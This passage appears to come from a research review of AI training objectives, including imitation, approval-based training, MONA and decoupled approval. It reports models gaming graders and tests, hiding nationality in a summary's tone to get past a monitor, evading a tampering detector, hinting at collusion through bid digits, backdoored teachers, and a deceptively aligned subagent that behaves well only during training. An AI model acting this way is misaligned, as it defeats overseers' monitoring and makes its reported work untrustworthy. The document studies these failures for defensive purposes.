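OpenAI has since adopted a policy against grading chains of thought, and has found it hard to follow. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that a new automated system found such grading in training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI saw no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The safety group Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in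 *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, check training tasks for flaws so that training doesn't reinforce exploits, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

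This advice conflicts with informed oversight. An approval-trained model needs a rater with the same information as the model, and the chain of thought is the best available source of that information. But if the rater uses the chain of thought to set the reward, training pushes the model to make it misleading. Developers can have a separate monitor read the reasoning and stop the run when something looks wrong, but this leaves the rater less informed than it could be. If they discard the bad answers and train again, a weaker form of the pressure to mislead returns. Imitation largely avoids the conflict, because the monitor's findings don't have to affect the score.

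### Does learning to exploit graders spread?

Finished models differ widely in how often they exploit graders. The startup Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* (2026). Reinforcement learning is standard at companies of this kind, so the choice of objective alone probably doesn't explain the spread. The quality of the training tasks and graders may matter as much. The test can't separate these causes because it compared products, not training methods.

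An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 tested the effect of bad graders more directly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it would otherwise refuse by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

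None of these experiments used an amplified overseer or compared a model trained to imitate an overseer with one trained to maximise the same overseer's approval. Gao and colleagues came closest, since they started from an imitation-trained model. The Anthropic result is mildly reassuring for an ordinary chatbot, because nobody grades most of its work. It is less reassuring for approval-based amplification, where the overseer grades the model's answers and then relies on copies of that model to help with the next round of grading.

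## What can still go wrong if the model only imitates?

A model trained to imitate gains nothing from fooling a rater, but it can still turn out bad. If the overseer is mistaken or corrupted, the model will learn to be the same. The model may pick up traits from the overseer's answers that nobody meant to teach. It may also acquire an aim of its own and imitate only until training ends.

### Copying an overseer who has gone wrong

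One bad input can spread a long way through a tree of consultations. Suppose an intruder leaves a persuasive argument in a log file for ignoring a certain server. The assistant who reads the log is convinced and repeats the argument in a report. The engineer who reads the report is convinced too, and so on up to the top. A convinced engineer may also include the argument in their questions, which carries it down the tree to people who never saw the log. By contrast, an ordinary slip, such as a misread date, affects only the answers that depend on it.

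Distillation then trains the model to reproduce the fault. Suppose each overseer consults ten copies of the model and repeats a corrupting answer whenever one of them gives it. If the copies initially do this one time in a million, the rate rises about tenfold per round to roughly 10% after five rounds, then reaches 63% after six. A majority vote among several copies wouldn't help, because reading one corrupting answer is enough to persuade this overseer.

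Tests of the trained model may not reveal the problem either. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues with a "backdoored" teacher, which behaves harmfully when the prompt contains a certain trigger. A clean student learned from this teacher on prompts that included the trigger. It picked up the harmful behaviour but also got better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. The attack needed both a corrupted teacher and poisoned prompts, so it isn't evidence that backdoors arise on their own.

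Some of an overseer's faults disappear when a model learns to imitate it. Richard Möhn, an independent researcher whom Christiano funded for nine months, wanted to know when amplification and distillation raise an overseer's failure rate and when they lower it. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to adapt the code from the 2018 amplification experiments to reinforcement learning and deliberately make the overseer fail.

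*Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reports Möhn's first results, from a very small model trained by supervised learning. The model became more reliable than the faulty overseer it learned from. Möhn found this encouraging, but said that the experiments gave few insights overall and that his own mistakes had made some of the other results useless.

A likely explanation is that random errors cancel out. Suppose the overseer in the 64-locker problem names a wrong locker 5% of the time, at random. The right locker then appears in 95% of the training answers and each wrong one in about 0.08%. A model that has learned these rates and always gives its most probable answer will be right every time, though one that samples from its probabilities will reproduce the 5% error rate. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if the overseer always reads a 6 as a 9, the model learns to do so too.

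Möhn didn't get as far as the comparison with reinforcement learning. He published notes on how to convert the system but no results from it, and he left the field in 2020 after two funds rejected his applications (*I'm leaving AI alignment*, 2020). His work therefore doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have averaged out the overseer's faults or amplified them, as Dai's argument predicts for any fault that raises the rating.

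### When a closer match makes the model worse

A model's answers can also get worse as it matches a decent teacher more closely. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this *teacher hacking* in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. For example, suppose 70% of a set of security reports should contain a warning. The teacher puts one in 65% of them, and the student starts at 80%. As the student moves towards 65%, it gets closer to the right figure until it reaches 70%, then moves away from it while still getting closer to the teacher.

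A student that hacks its teacher still matches the teacher on new prompts, so the usual check on held-out examples doesn't reveal the problem. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

Tiapkin and colleagues used a language model with 3 billion parameters as the ground truth to measure against. They trained a smaller teacher and a smaller student each on some of this model's answers, and then trained the student on the teacher's next-token probabilities. In the main test, on summarisation, the teacher had 800 million parameters and the student had 250 million. The student made 50 passes through 200,000 prompts.

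When the student trained on a fixed set of teacher answers, its distance from the large model fell and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. The same thing happened in translation and instruction-following. It didn't happen when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every batch, or when the student made only one to three passes over the fixed set. Having the student write new answers for 10% of batches stopped it from getting steadily worse, and 50% prevented the problem completely. When writing new answers during training was impractical, it also helped to collect two or three answers per prompt in advance or, on two of the three tasks, to cover more prompts with the same number of answers.

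The harm in these experiments probably came from training on the same answers too many times, though a student could overshoot as in the warnings example even with fresh answers. This matters for iterated amplification because answers from an overseer that includes a person are expensive, and developers will want to reuse them. Christiano and colleagues trained a second network to predict the human's part, which makes fresh answers cheap but adds another imperfect teacher.

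The experiments also suggest a way to detect teacher hacking without knowing the truth. With fresh answers, the student's distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, and teacher hacking coincided with a departure from that line. Developers could look for such a departure even on tasks beyond human scale, where they can compare the model with the overseer but not with a correct answer.

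Later work tries to identify which parts of an imperfect teacher's guidance are worth following. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) first trains the student on problems the teacher solved. It then measures how that training changes the likelihood of the student's attempts at problems the teacher failed, and uses the change to weight those attempts. The method gained up to 2.7 percentage points on mathematics and programming, but it requires knowing which problems the teacher solved.

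In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the variant with the highest task success agreed with its teacher least often, 57% of the time compared with 63 to 78% for the others. It also used about three times as much text from the teacher, so we can't attribute its success to the disagreement.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fresh answers don't prevent every unwanted transfer. In *subliminal learning*, a student takes on one of its teacher's traits from data unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues identified the effect by having teachers that favoured a particular animal write number sequences. They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal, but students trained on the sequences still came to share the preference.

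A student that imitates a teacher can also pick up the teacher's hidden preferences. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter teacher had a hidden preference for cats. A student trained on its sequences chose cats in 91.1% of its responses, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on an unbiased teacher's sequences.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric explanation. Treat all of a model's parameters together as a single point, θ₀. Giving the teacher its preference moves it a distance ε in some direction Δ, to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ has length 1. The student starts at θ₀, and training on the numbers moves it by a small step δ. Its squared distance from the teacher changes by

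|δ|² − 2ε(δ·Δ)

where δ·Δ measures how far the step goes in the teacher's direction. If this is positive and the step is small enough, the student ends up closer to the teacher, and the part of the step in that direction also strengthens the preference. For example, with only two parameters, a student at (0, 0) and a teacher at (0.6, 0.8) are a distance of 1 apart. If learning the numbers moves the student to (0.2, 0), the distance falls to 0.89, although nothing in the data was about the teacher's preference.

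This explanation assumes that the student and teacher start from the same point, and Cloud and colleagues didn't find transfer between models with different starting points. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared start makes a big difference but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number sequences from biased teachers, using small models (mostly with 160 million parameters), and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than any student of an unbiased teacher. Fewer than about 5% would by chance.

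| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
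| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only those frequencies, between 40 and 92% of the transfer remained for one family of models and between 5 and 36% for another.

They also tried on-policy distillation, where the student writes the training text. The preference passed to the student faster than through number sequences. So using fresh text from the student prevents teacher hacking but doesn't prevent subliminal learning.

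A teacher's measured bias doesn't reliably predict how much bias it will pass on, either. In one test, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents that stated it. When they put the statements at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased, but their students picked up much less of the bias.

In iterated amplification, copies of the model help produce the overseer's answers, and the next model may start from the same base. Transfer was strongest when teacher and student shared a base. Suppose developers find that the current model is biased and retrain the original base on the overseer's server assessments, which copies of the biased model helped produce. An engineer could read every assessment, find nothing wrong, and still pass the bias on. The person's own contribution to the assessments might weaken the transfer, but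 none of these experiments used a person as the teacher.

### Imitating only during training

Suppose the model's answers match the overseer's throughout training. That still doesn't show why it gives them, and Hubinger assesses inner alignment separately from the objective in his catalogue of proposals. In 2019, he and several colleagues described *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training so that training won't change its goals. Applied to an imitator, the argument goes as follows:

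1. Developers train a network to predict what a human would do.
2. One network that would succeed simply works out what the human would do and outputs that.
3. Another contains a goal-directed part, or *subagent*, that controls the output. It knows that it is running on a computer on Earth, that imitating badly during training would change its parameters, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
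4. The subagent imitates well during training, which preserves its goal, and acts on the goal afterwards.
5. Both networks get the same score in training, so the score can't show which one the developers have.

Hubinger and his colleagues claimed only that this might happen. Their examples involved reinforcement learning, though Hubinger maintains that the argument applies to all machine learning.

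In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) contend that the argument for existential risk from AI fails for imitators. They first argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. They think anyone who claims that training for imitation would produce such a model should have to justify every step of the argument.

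They find two such steps that fail. One is the assumption that the subagent knows its choices can affect the world outside the computation. The subagent exists only because it helps the network predict, and it can do that even if its world consists only of the computation of a single prediction. It may know a great deal about Earth, since it has to predict people who live there, but it has never observed its choices affecting anything outside the computation. Believing that they do would add complexity that training doesn't require.

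The other is that the subagent could protect itself from change. To imitate well, the network must also contain a part that computes what the human would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output, which Cohen and Hutter consider trivial. Training adjusts parameters to improve prediction, so it should degrade the subagent or repurpose its parameters. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the subagent shares its parameters with the part that imitates, they still expect it to degrade, much as a network that can recognise both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognise music if it were trained only on pictures.

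Christiano also raises a stranger worry, though he isn't sure it is correct. A good predictor has to consider many explanations of its data. In some of them, intelligent beings elsewhere produce the data and are waiting to insert a deliberate error that serves their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings could match our data exactly only by luck. They argue that the predictor should prefer an explanation without the beings, in which the data is drawn at random from the same range of worlds, because it is simpler and fits equally well.

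I put more weight on the point about the subagent's knowledge than on the one about its parameters. Subliminal learning gives some reason to doubt that training reliably removes whatever doesn't help with the task, since student models trained only on numbers acquired a liking for cats. But a liking for cats is very different from a hidden plan, and the students got it from a teacher that already had it.

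Other objections concern whether human behaviour is evidence that an imitator would be safe. One reader of the paper pointed out that we have no data on what people would do if they suddenly acquired total power, so the fact that nobody has taken over the world is weak evidence about what an imitator would do if it could. The reader still thought imitation was probably safe, because it is unlikely to give AI systems such power. Another reader replied that there would probably be many imitators, each limited by the others and by everyone else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which doesn't address Cohen and Hutter directly, warns that an AI trained on human text will also absorb malice, self-preservation and the pursuit of power. It considers this especially worrying if the AI is more capable than the people it learned from and can act faster and on a larger scale.

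### Does the argument cover an amplified overseer?

Cohen and Hutter write only about imitating humans. Their argument from the target applies fairly directly to the first round of iterated amplification, where the overseer is close to an ordinary human because its assistants are of little use. Later overseers may be able to do things that no person has done, and there is no historical record of how they behave. A perfect imitator of such an overseer is safe only if the overseer is, and that depends on the disputed question of whether a tree made up of good people is itself good.

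Cohen and Hutter's answers to two of the other arguments in the paper also weaken as the overseer gets stronger. The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler idea and pursue the goal by dangerous means. Cohen and Hutter reply that human behaviour is easy to tell apart from optimal behaviour. But an overseer such as an engineer with a million assistants might plan far better than any person, and the closer the overseer's plans come to optimal, the harder it would be to tell the two ideas apart from the training data.

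Yudkowsky argued that a model able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that people plan rather lazily, and that a routine can compute a plan without carrying it out. But an imitator of an amplified overseer would need much stronger planning ability, and its output could be a plan that people intend to follow.

The argument about parameters carries over better, because it concerns the training method and not who is being imitated. But it covers only pure imitation, and current frontier language models also go through reinforcement learning, usually with a KL penalty for drifting from a model trained to predict text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on that penalty.

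The claim that a subagent never sees its choices affect the outside world is also weaker in iterated amplification. The model's answers go to a person, who uses them to write the answers that the next model trains on. The questions a later model receives may therefore contain traces of earlier models' answers, which would make it less of a needless complication for the model to represent its outputs as having lasting effects.

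## Which objectives give the model a reason to plan beyond its current answer?

Training encourages a model to plan ahead if later rewards count in favour of earlier actions. This encourages plans that people want, such as accepting a worse result today for a better one next week, but also plans they don't want, such as arranging high ratings for itself. *Myopic* training scores each answer alone, so it encourages neither kind of plan.

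### A loss today for a gain tomorrow

Suppose the network audit lasts two days and the engineer rates the model's work at the end of each day. On the first day, the model can leave the alarm settings alone or raise the threshold so that fewer alarms go off. The engineer sees no reason to raise the threshold, so she rates that choice 0.2 lower than leaving the settings alone. On the second day, the model reports on the alarms, and a report with fewer alarms looks better.

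| First-day action | Rating on day 1 | Rating on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the settings alone | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Raise the threshold | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

If the algorithm adds up the engineer's ratings, raising the threshold scores 0.3 higher, so training makes it more common. If the algorithm instead trains each day's action on that day's rating alone, raising the threshold scores 0.2 lower under the same ratings, and training makes it rarer.

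Many algorithms multiply a reward that arrives one step later by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Raising the threshold then increases the total discounted reward if 0.5γ is more than 0.2, which means γ must be above 0.4. Setting γ to zero gives *per-step myopia*.

Per-step training doesn't distinguish between tricks and useful preparation. If the model had spent the first day installing better logging software and the engineer had marked it down by 0.2 for wasting time, the training would have discouraged that too.

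Ordinary reinforcement learning has a weaker limit, *per-episode myopia*. It adds up rewards within an episode and ignores everything afterwards. If each month's audit is a separate episode, training doesn't reward the model for a change in June that makes July's audit easier. Iterated amplification has a similar boundary between rounds. An answer in round three may influence how the overseer rates answers in round four, but the round-three score doesn't include that effect.

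Developers can accidentally undo per-episode myopia. Suppose they train twenty copies, each on its own network, and keep the one with the highest average rating over a year. They are more likely to keep a copy that happens to make its own later audits easier, even though no update rewarded it for this.

### Where the three objectives fall

The approval objective is designed to give the model no reason to plan beyond the current step, but a step can be long. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the model could react to. By this definition, an hour of running commands and reading the results contains many steps, but a ten-page assessment written in one go is a single step. The model therefore has good reason to plan page ten while writing page one.

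Rating every step is not enough to make training myopic. Developers of reasoning models sometimes use *process supervision*, in which a rater scores each step of the work. If the algorithm adds those scores together, as standard reinforcement learning does, an early step still gets credit for later scores. This is similar to the alarm example, where the engineer rates both days. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the approval objective, because people rate individual responses and training treats each response separately.

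Recursive reward modelling normally sums rewards over an episode, so it gives the model a reason to raise the alarm threshold. It is myopic only when an episode is a single answer, as it might be for a question-answering system.

Imitation gives the model no reward to plan for, and later events don't affect its score. But Hubinger points out that a model optimizing its accuracy over many answers could have a reason to make the engineer more predictable during amplification. The engineer consults the model and then writes an answer, which the next round trains the model to predict. If detailed advice leads the engineer to write any of eight answers with equal probability, the best possible prediction has an average log-probability of log(1/8), or about −2.1. If bland advice always leads to the same answer, the model can predict it perfectly and score 0.

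A non-myopic imitator could therefore simplify its advice to make the engineer easier to predict, which would make the advice less useful. Log-probability training doesn't reinforce this simplification, because it scores the advice only against what the overseer would have advised. Hubinger concludes that enforcing myopia might make amplification more competitive as well as safer.

### Short-sighted training, far-sighted models

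Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, uses *partial agency* for systems that optimise some of their effects and leave others alone. A weather forecaster, for example, adjusts the forecast to fit the weather but doesn't try to make the weather match the forecast. A myopic training algorithm is partial in this way. Anyone can read the algorithm's code to see which rewards count towards which actions, but the trained network contains no such code to read.

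As with deceptive alignment, the score doesn't show why a network gives its answers, so a network that optimizes for next month may do as well in training as one that optimizes only for today. Myopic training discourages planning ahead when it lowers the current score. Each time the model raises the threshold during training, it loses 0.2, which makes it less likely to do so again. A model that waited until after training to raise the threshold would never lose these points.

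Farquhar and colleagues note that far-sighted behaviour can also arise in less sinister ways. For example, language models learn to predict one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A developer may also have given the model a character with lasting aims, which it might pursue even where its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage them.

They also show that, contrary to intuition, a longer horizon doesn't always lead to a higher total reward. In their counterexample, an agent that looks one step ahead gets the maximum total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 along a first path and −1, 10 and −100 along a second would produce this. The one-step agent prefers 1 to −1, so it takes the first path and eventually gets the 100. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path.

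A short-sighted agent could also carry out a long trick by luck, if every step happened to look good in the short term. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such tricks, but the possibility means they can't prove that myopic training rules out any particular class of them.

A developer could instead check the trained model. Hubinger calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by some fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and non-myopic if it chooses by the output's consequences. In his version of imitative amplification, Amp(M) inspects the model every time the training target changes. Looking for deception directly may fail because a deceptive model would try to hide it. Myopia rules out deception and might be easier to verify, though the overseer would need tools that show how a network chooses its outputs.

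### Asking the person now or later

Demski also distinguishes two ways of using a person's judgement, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same plan. Demski starts with a simpler case, in which a program does the scoring. An agent that tries to maximise the program's output could do very well by editing the program. If the agent instead uses the current program to score its plans, it has no such incentive, because the current program gives "edit the program" a low score.

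Now suppose a person takes the program's place, and the model is considering a plan to convince the engineer that the backup servers don't matter and then submit a report that leaves them out. The plan is excellent if the model maximises the rating the engineer will give afterwards, but terrible if the model goes by what the engineer thinks of the plan today, because the engineer doesn't want to be fooled. Demski suggested in 2018 that Christiano's approval-directed agents could be understood as agents of the second kind.

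Human pride may be an existing example of evaluation by a present judge. A junior engineer might take pride in her honesty because a mentor she admires values it. She would love the mentor's praise, and a clever lie might win it. But when she considers lying, she imagines what the mentor would think of the lie, and that puts her off before the real mentor hears anything. If this is how pride works, an agent can be guided by a present judge and still be intelligent and get things done, though the example doesn't show how to build a machine that works the same way.

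There are two difficulties. First, no person can inspect every plan. People consider several plans a second in everyday life, and a capable AI would consider far more, in terms that an outsider might find unreadable. The AI therefore needs a learned stand-in for the person, which may be wrong. Second, the stand-in is limited to what the person knows. If the AI thinks of an experiment in a branch of chemistry that nobody has heard of, the imagined person would not know whether to approve it. Amplification is meant to help with the second difficulty, since an engineer with many assistants can understand more plans.

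The objectives in this report only partly match Demski's two kinds of agent. Reward training over a month relies on the engineer's judgment after weeks of the model's influence. Approval training shortens that period to the time it takes to read one answer, but a persuasive answer can still change the judge.

### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) asked how to train an agent that can influence every channel through which it gets feedback. They started from approval feedback and per-step myopia, and found that standard algorithms still reward tampering.

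Suppose the engineer's ratings reach the training algorithm through a dashboard that the model can edit. The engineer rates an honest report 0.9 and editing the dashboard 0.1, but the edit adds 10 to the next rating shown there. The algorithm receives 0.9 for the report and 10.1 for the edit, so it trains the model to edit. The model doesn't need to plan ahead for this to happen, because the edit corrupts its own rating.

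The safest remedy would be for the model to describe each action and wait for a rating before carrying it out, as the present-judge idea requires, but that is too slow for most purposes. Decoupled approval has a similar effect. The model chooses two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and training updates the policy only on the rated action.

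If the model chooses each action half the time, it edits the dashboard in half of all cases, whichever action it asked about. The report then gets an average of 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 and the edit gets 0.1 + 5 = 5.1, so the report is ahead by 0.8, as it should be. In general, if V(k) is the true rating of the action k that the model asks about and c is the corruption, the expected update is

Σ π(k) V(k) ∇log π(k) + E[c] Σ π(k) ∇log π(k)

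The second sum is always zero because each of its terms equals ∇π(k), and the probabilities add up to 1 however the model changes. This leaves the update the model would have received from honest feedback.

To test this, Uesato and colleagues used a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stores each rating, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The agent's task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the agent should take the small ones first. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

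The experiments used two kinds of algorithm. *Q-learning* estimates a score for every action and picks the action with the highest score, while *policy gradient* methods, such as REINFORCE, adjust the policy directly. In the table, "secure" means that the agent trained on feedback it couldn't corrupt.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
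| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Imitation, secure | 8% | 14.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, secure | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopia. The approval agents tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to an apple, but they didn't seek the blocks out, because arranging a later chance to tamper earned nothing. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The 6% in the bottom row is probably accidental, since that agent gained nothing from moving the blocks.

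Penalizing detected tampering did not help. The detector had caught every case in a test on a separate agent, but an agent trained against it learned to shift both blocks slightly, one after the other, and got past the detector in 46% of episodes.

Imitation did well with secure feedback but considerably worse when the agent had to read the demonstrator's actions from the blocks. The researchers attributed this largely to how the blocks worked. The result is a reminder that an imitator's training data also reaches it through some physical channel.

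In the experiments, the ratings came from a network that had already learned the task, not from humans. The network had no information about tampering, so it did not tend to give tampering low ratings. A human rater would also have a harder job than usual, because they would have to judge actions that nobody had carried out, without seeing their effects.

A bigger limitation for iterated amplification is that decoupling assumes corruption affects all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues admit that this assumption fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the rating only when the rater is considering that same action. A persuasive false assessment of the servers is such an action, so decoupling doesn't protect the engineer from it, although it does protect the dashboard. The engineer has to read the assessment to rate it, and is persuaded whether or not the model has also sent it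 to anyone else.

### How MONA divides the work

MONA accepts that a single answer may fool its rater and concentrates on tricks that need several steps. Farquhar and colleagues define *multi-step reward hacking* as an undesired strategy that gets a high return and includes at least two steps that were necessary together and insufficient separately. At each step, the model picks the action that maximises

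immediate reward + approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action improves future prospects.

In the two-day audit, the engineer sees no future benefit in a higher alarm threshold and adds nothing to its rating, so it stays 0.2 behind. The engineer may well expect better logging software to help, though, and if they estimate the benefit at 0.4, installing it comes out 0.2 ahead. The model learns to install the software, which makes sense to the engineer, and doesn't learn to raise the threshold, even though the engineer never realised that raising it was a trick.

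Farquhar and colleagues also use a causal diagram to prove what different agents have an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can raise its score by affecting that thing. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action leads to and the two parts of its score for that action. The MONA agent therefore has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of the current step, but not to prepare the overseer to approve of the next one.

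### Three tests of MONA

Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods received the same ratings in the language-model tests, so the only difference was whether later scores counted towards earlier steps. Those tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024.

In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. (Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.)

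With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests it could pass without solving the problem. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it settled on programs that always returned the same value. The model trained with MONA wrote a correct one-line sort. It scored lower than the ordinary model on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. The experiment used ten training runs for each method.

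In the second environment, the model assessed loan applications in two stages. It wrote a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that the "right" decision always matched nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English) but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

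With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above 0.4 while rarely triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances in warmer terms for Welsh applicants and more doubtful terms for English ones, and then to use that tone when deciding. Changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality had no effect on its score.

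The monitor wasn't the reason the model hid nationality in the tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it in the tone. They suspect that earlier training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly, so using tone was easier to learn.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, and a camera ends the episode once it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can push a box in front of the camera first and then score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, summarises the data that the MONA team released for its neural-network version:

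| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent looked in this environment. With perfect approval, an agent with a horizon of one step behaved as intended, and agents with longer horizons increasingly blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though for some horizons it completed the task without cheating. If the trick needed more boxes, and therefore more steps, a longer horizon was safe. Outside a toy world, a developer wouldn't know the length of the shortest trick and would have to assume it was short.

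In another run, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. A myopic objective can therefore remove a multi-step trick that the agent already knows, at least when each round of training gives the agent a chance to use it. This result counters the objection that MONA may never have discovered the trick.

A fourth environment produced no clear result. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to collude by taking turns winning at low prices. The models tried several ways to collude, including hiding their spending limits in the digits of their bids, but soon went back to competing. Models trained with MONA also ended up competing.

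These tests are small. The language-model episodes had only two steps, and the researchers built every environment to contain a tempting trick. The two methods differed only in whether they summed rewards, so the tests support the claim that summing rewards teaches the model to prepare its own later success. They don't measure how often such tricks would arise in ordinary work.

### What MONA gives up

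A MONA agent almost always gets less measured reward than an ordinary one. In the coding and loan tests, it lost only reward that the designers didn't want it to get. But when the overseer can't follow a good strategy, the agent performs worse at the intended task. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to leading players and later proved brilliant. An overseer rating that move in advance wouldn't have approved of it.

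MONA can still do better than imitation. Suppose the approval for an action is the reward that an expert would collect after it. At every step, MONA then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this earns at least as much reward as the expert does, whereas a perfect imitator earns exactly as much. If the approval were instead based on the reward that perfect play would collect, MONA would play perfectly.

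The MONA paper does not recommend the method for current systems and suggests improving monitoring first. It also stresses that MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding environment, the model could still write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm. With a very capable model, a safe step might be very short.

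### When approval depends on outcomes

The weakest point is the source of the approval. Suppose the engineer rates the first day's work at the end of the second day and takes the outcome into account. Raising the alarm threshold loses 0.2 for being pointless, then gains some fraction w of the 0.5 improvement in the report. The net gain is positive when w is above 0.4, which is the same condition as for the discount factor. The algorithm is still myopic, but the engineer has included part of the later reward in the earlier rating.

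Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a separate copy of Gemini that did no further learning, let it make the decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model under training had no reason to cooperate with its future self, but it quickly learned to cooperate with the other copy by encoding the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. The other copy detected this without being trained to.

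They set out six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer rates an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects any plan the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the model carries on | Rejects plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning the trick behind it |
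| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and rates the result | The model may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the model finish the task in a simulator | Allows any trick that works in the simulator |
| Watches what really happens | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

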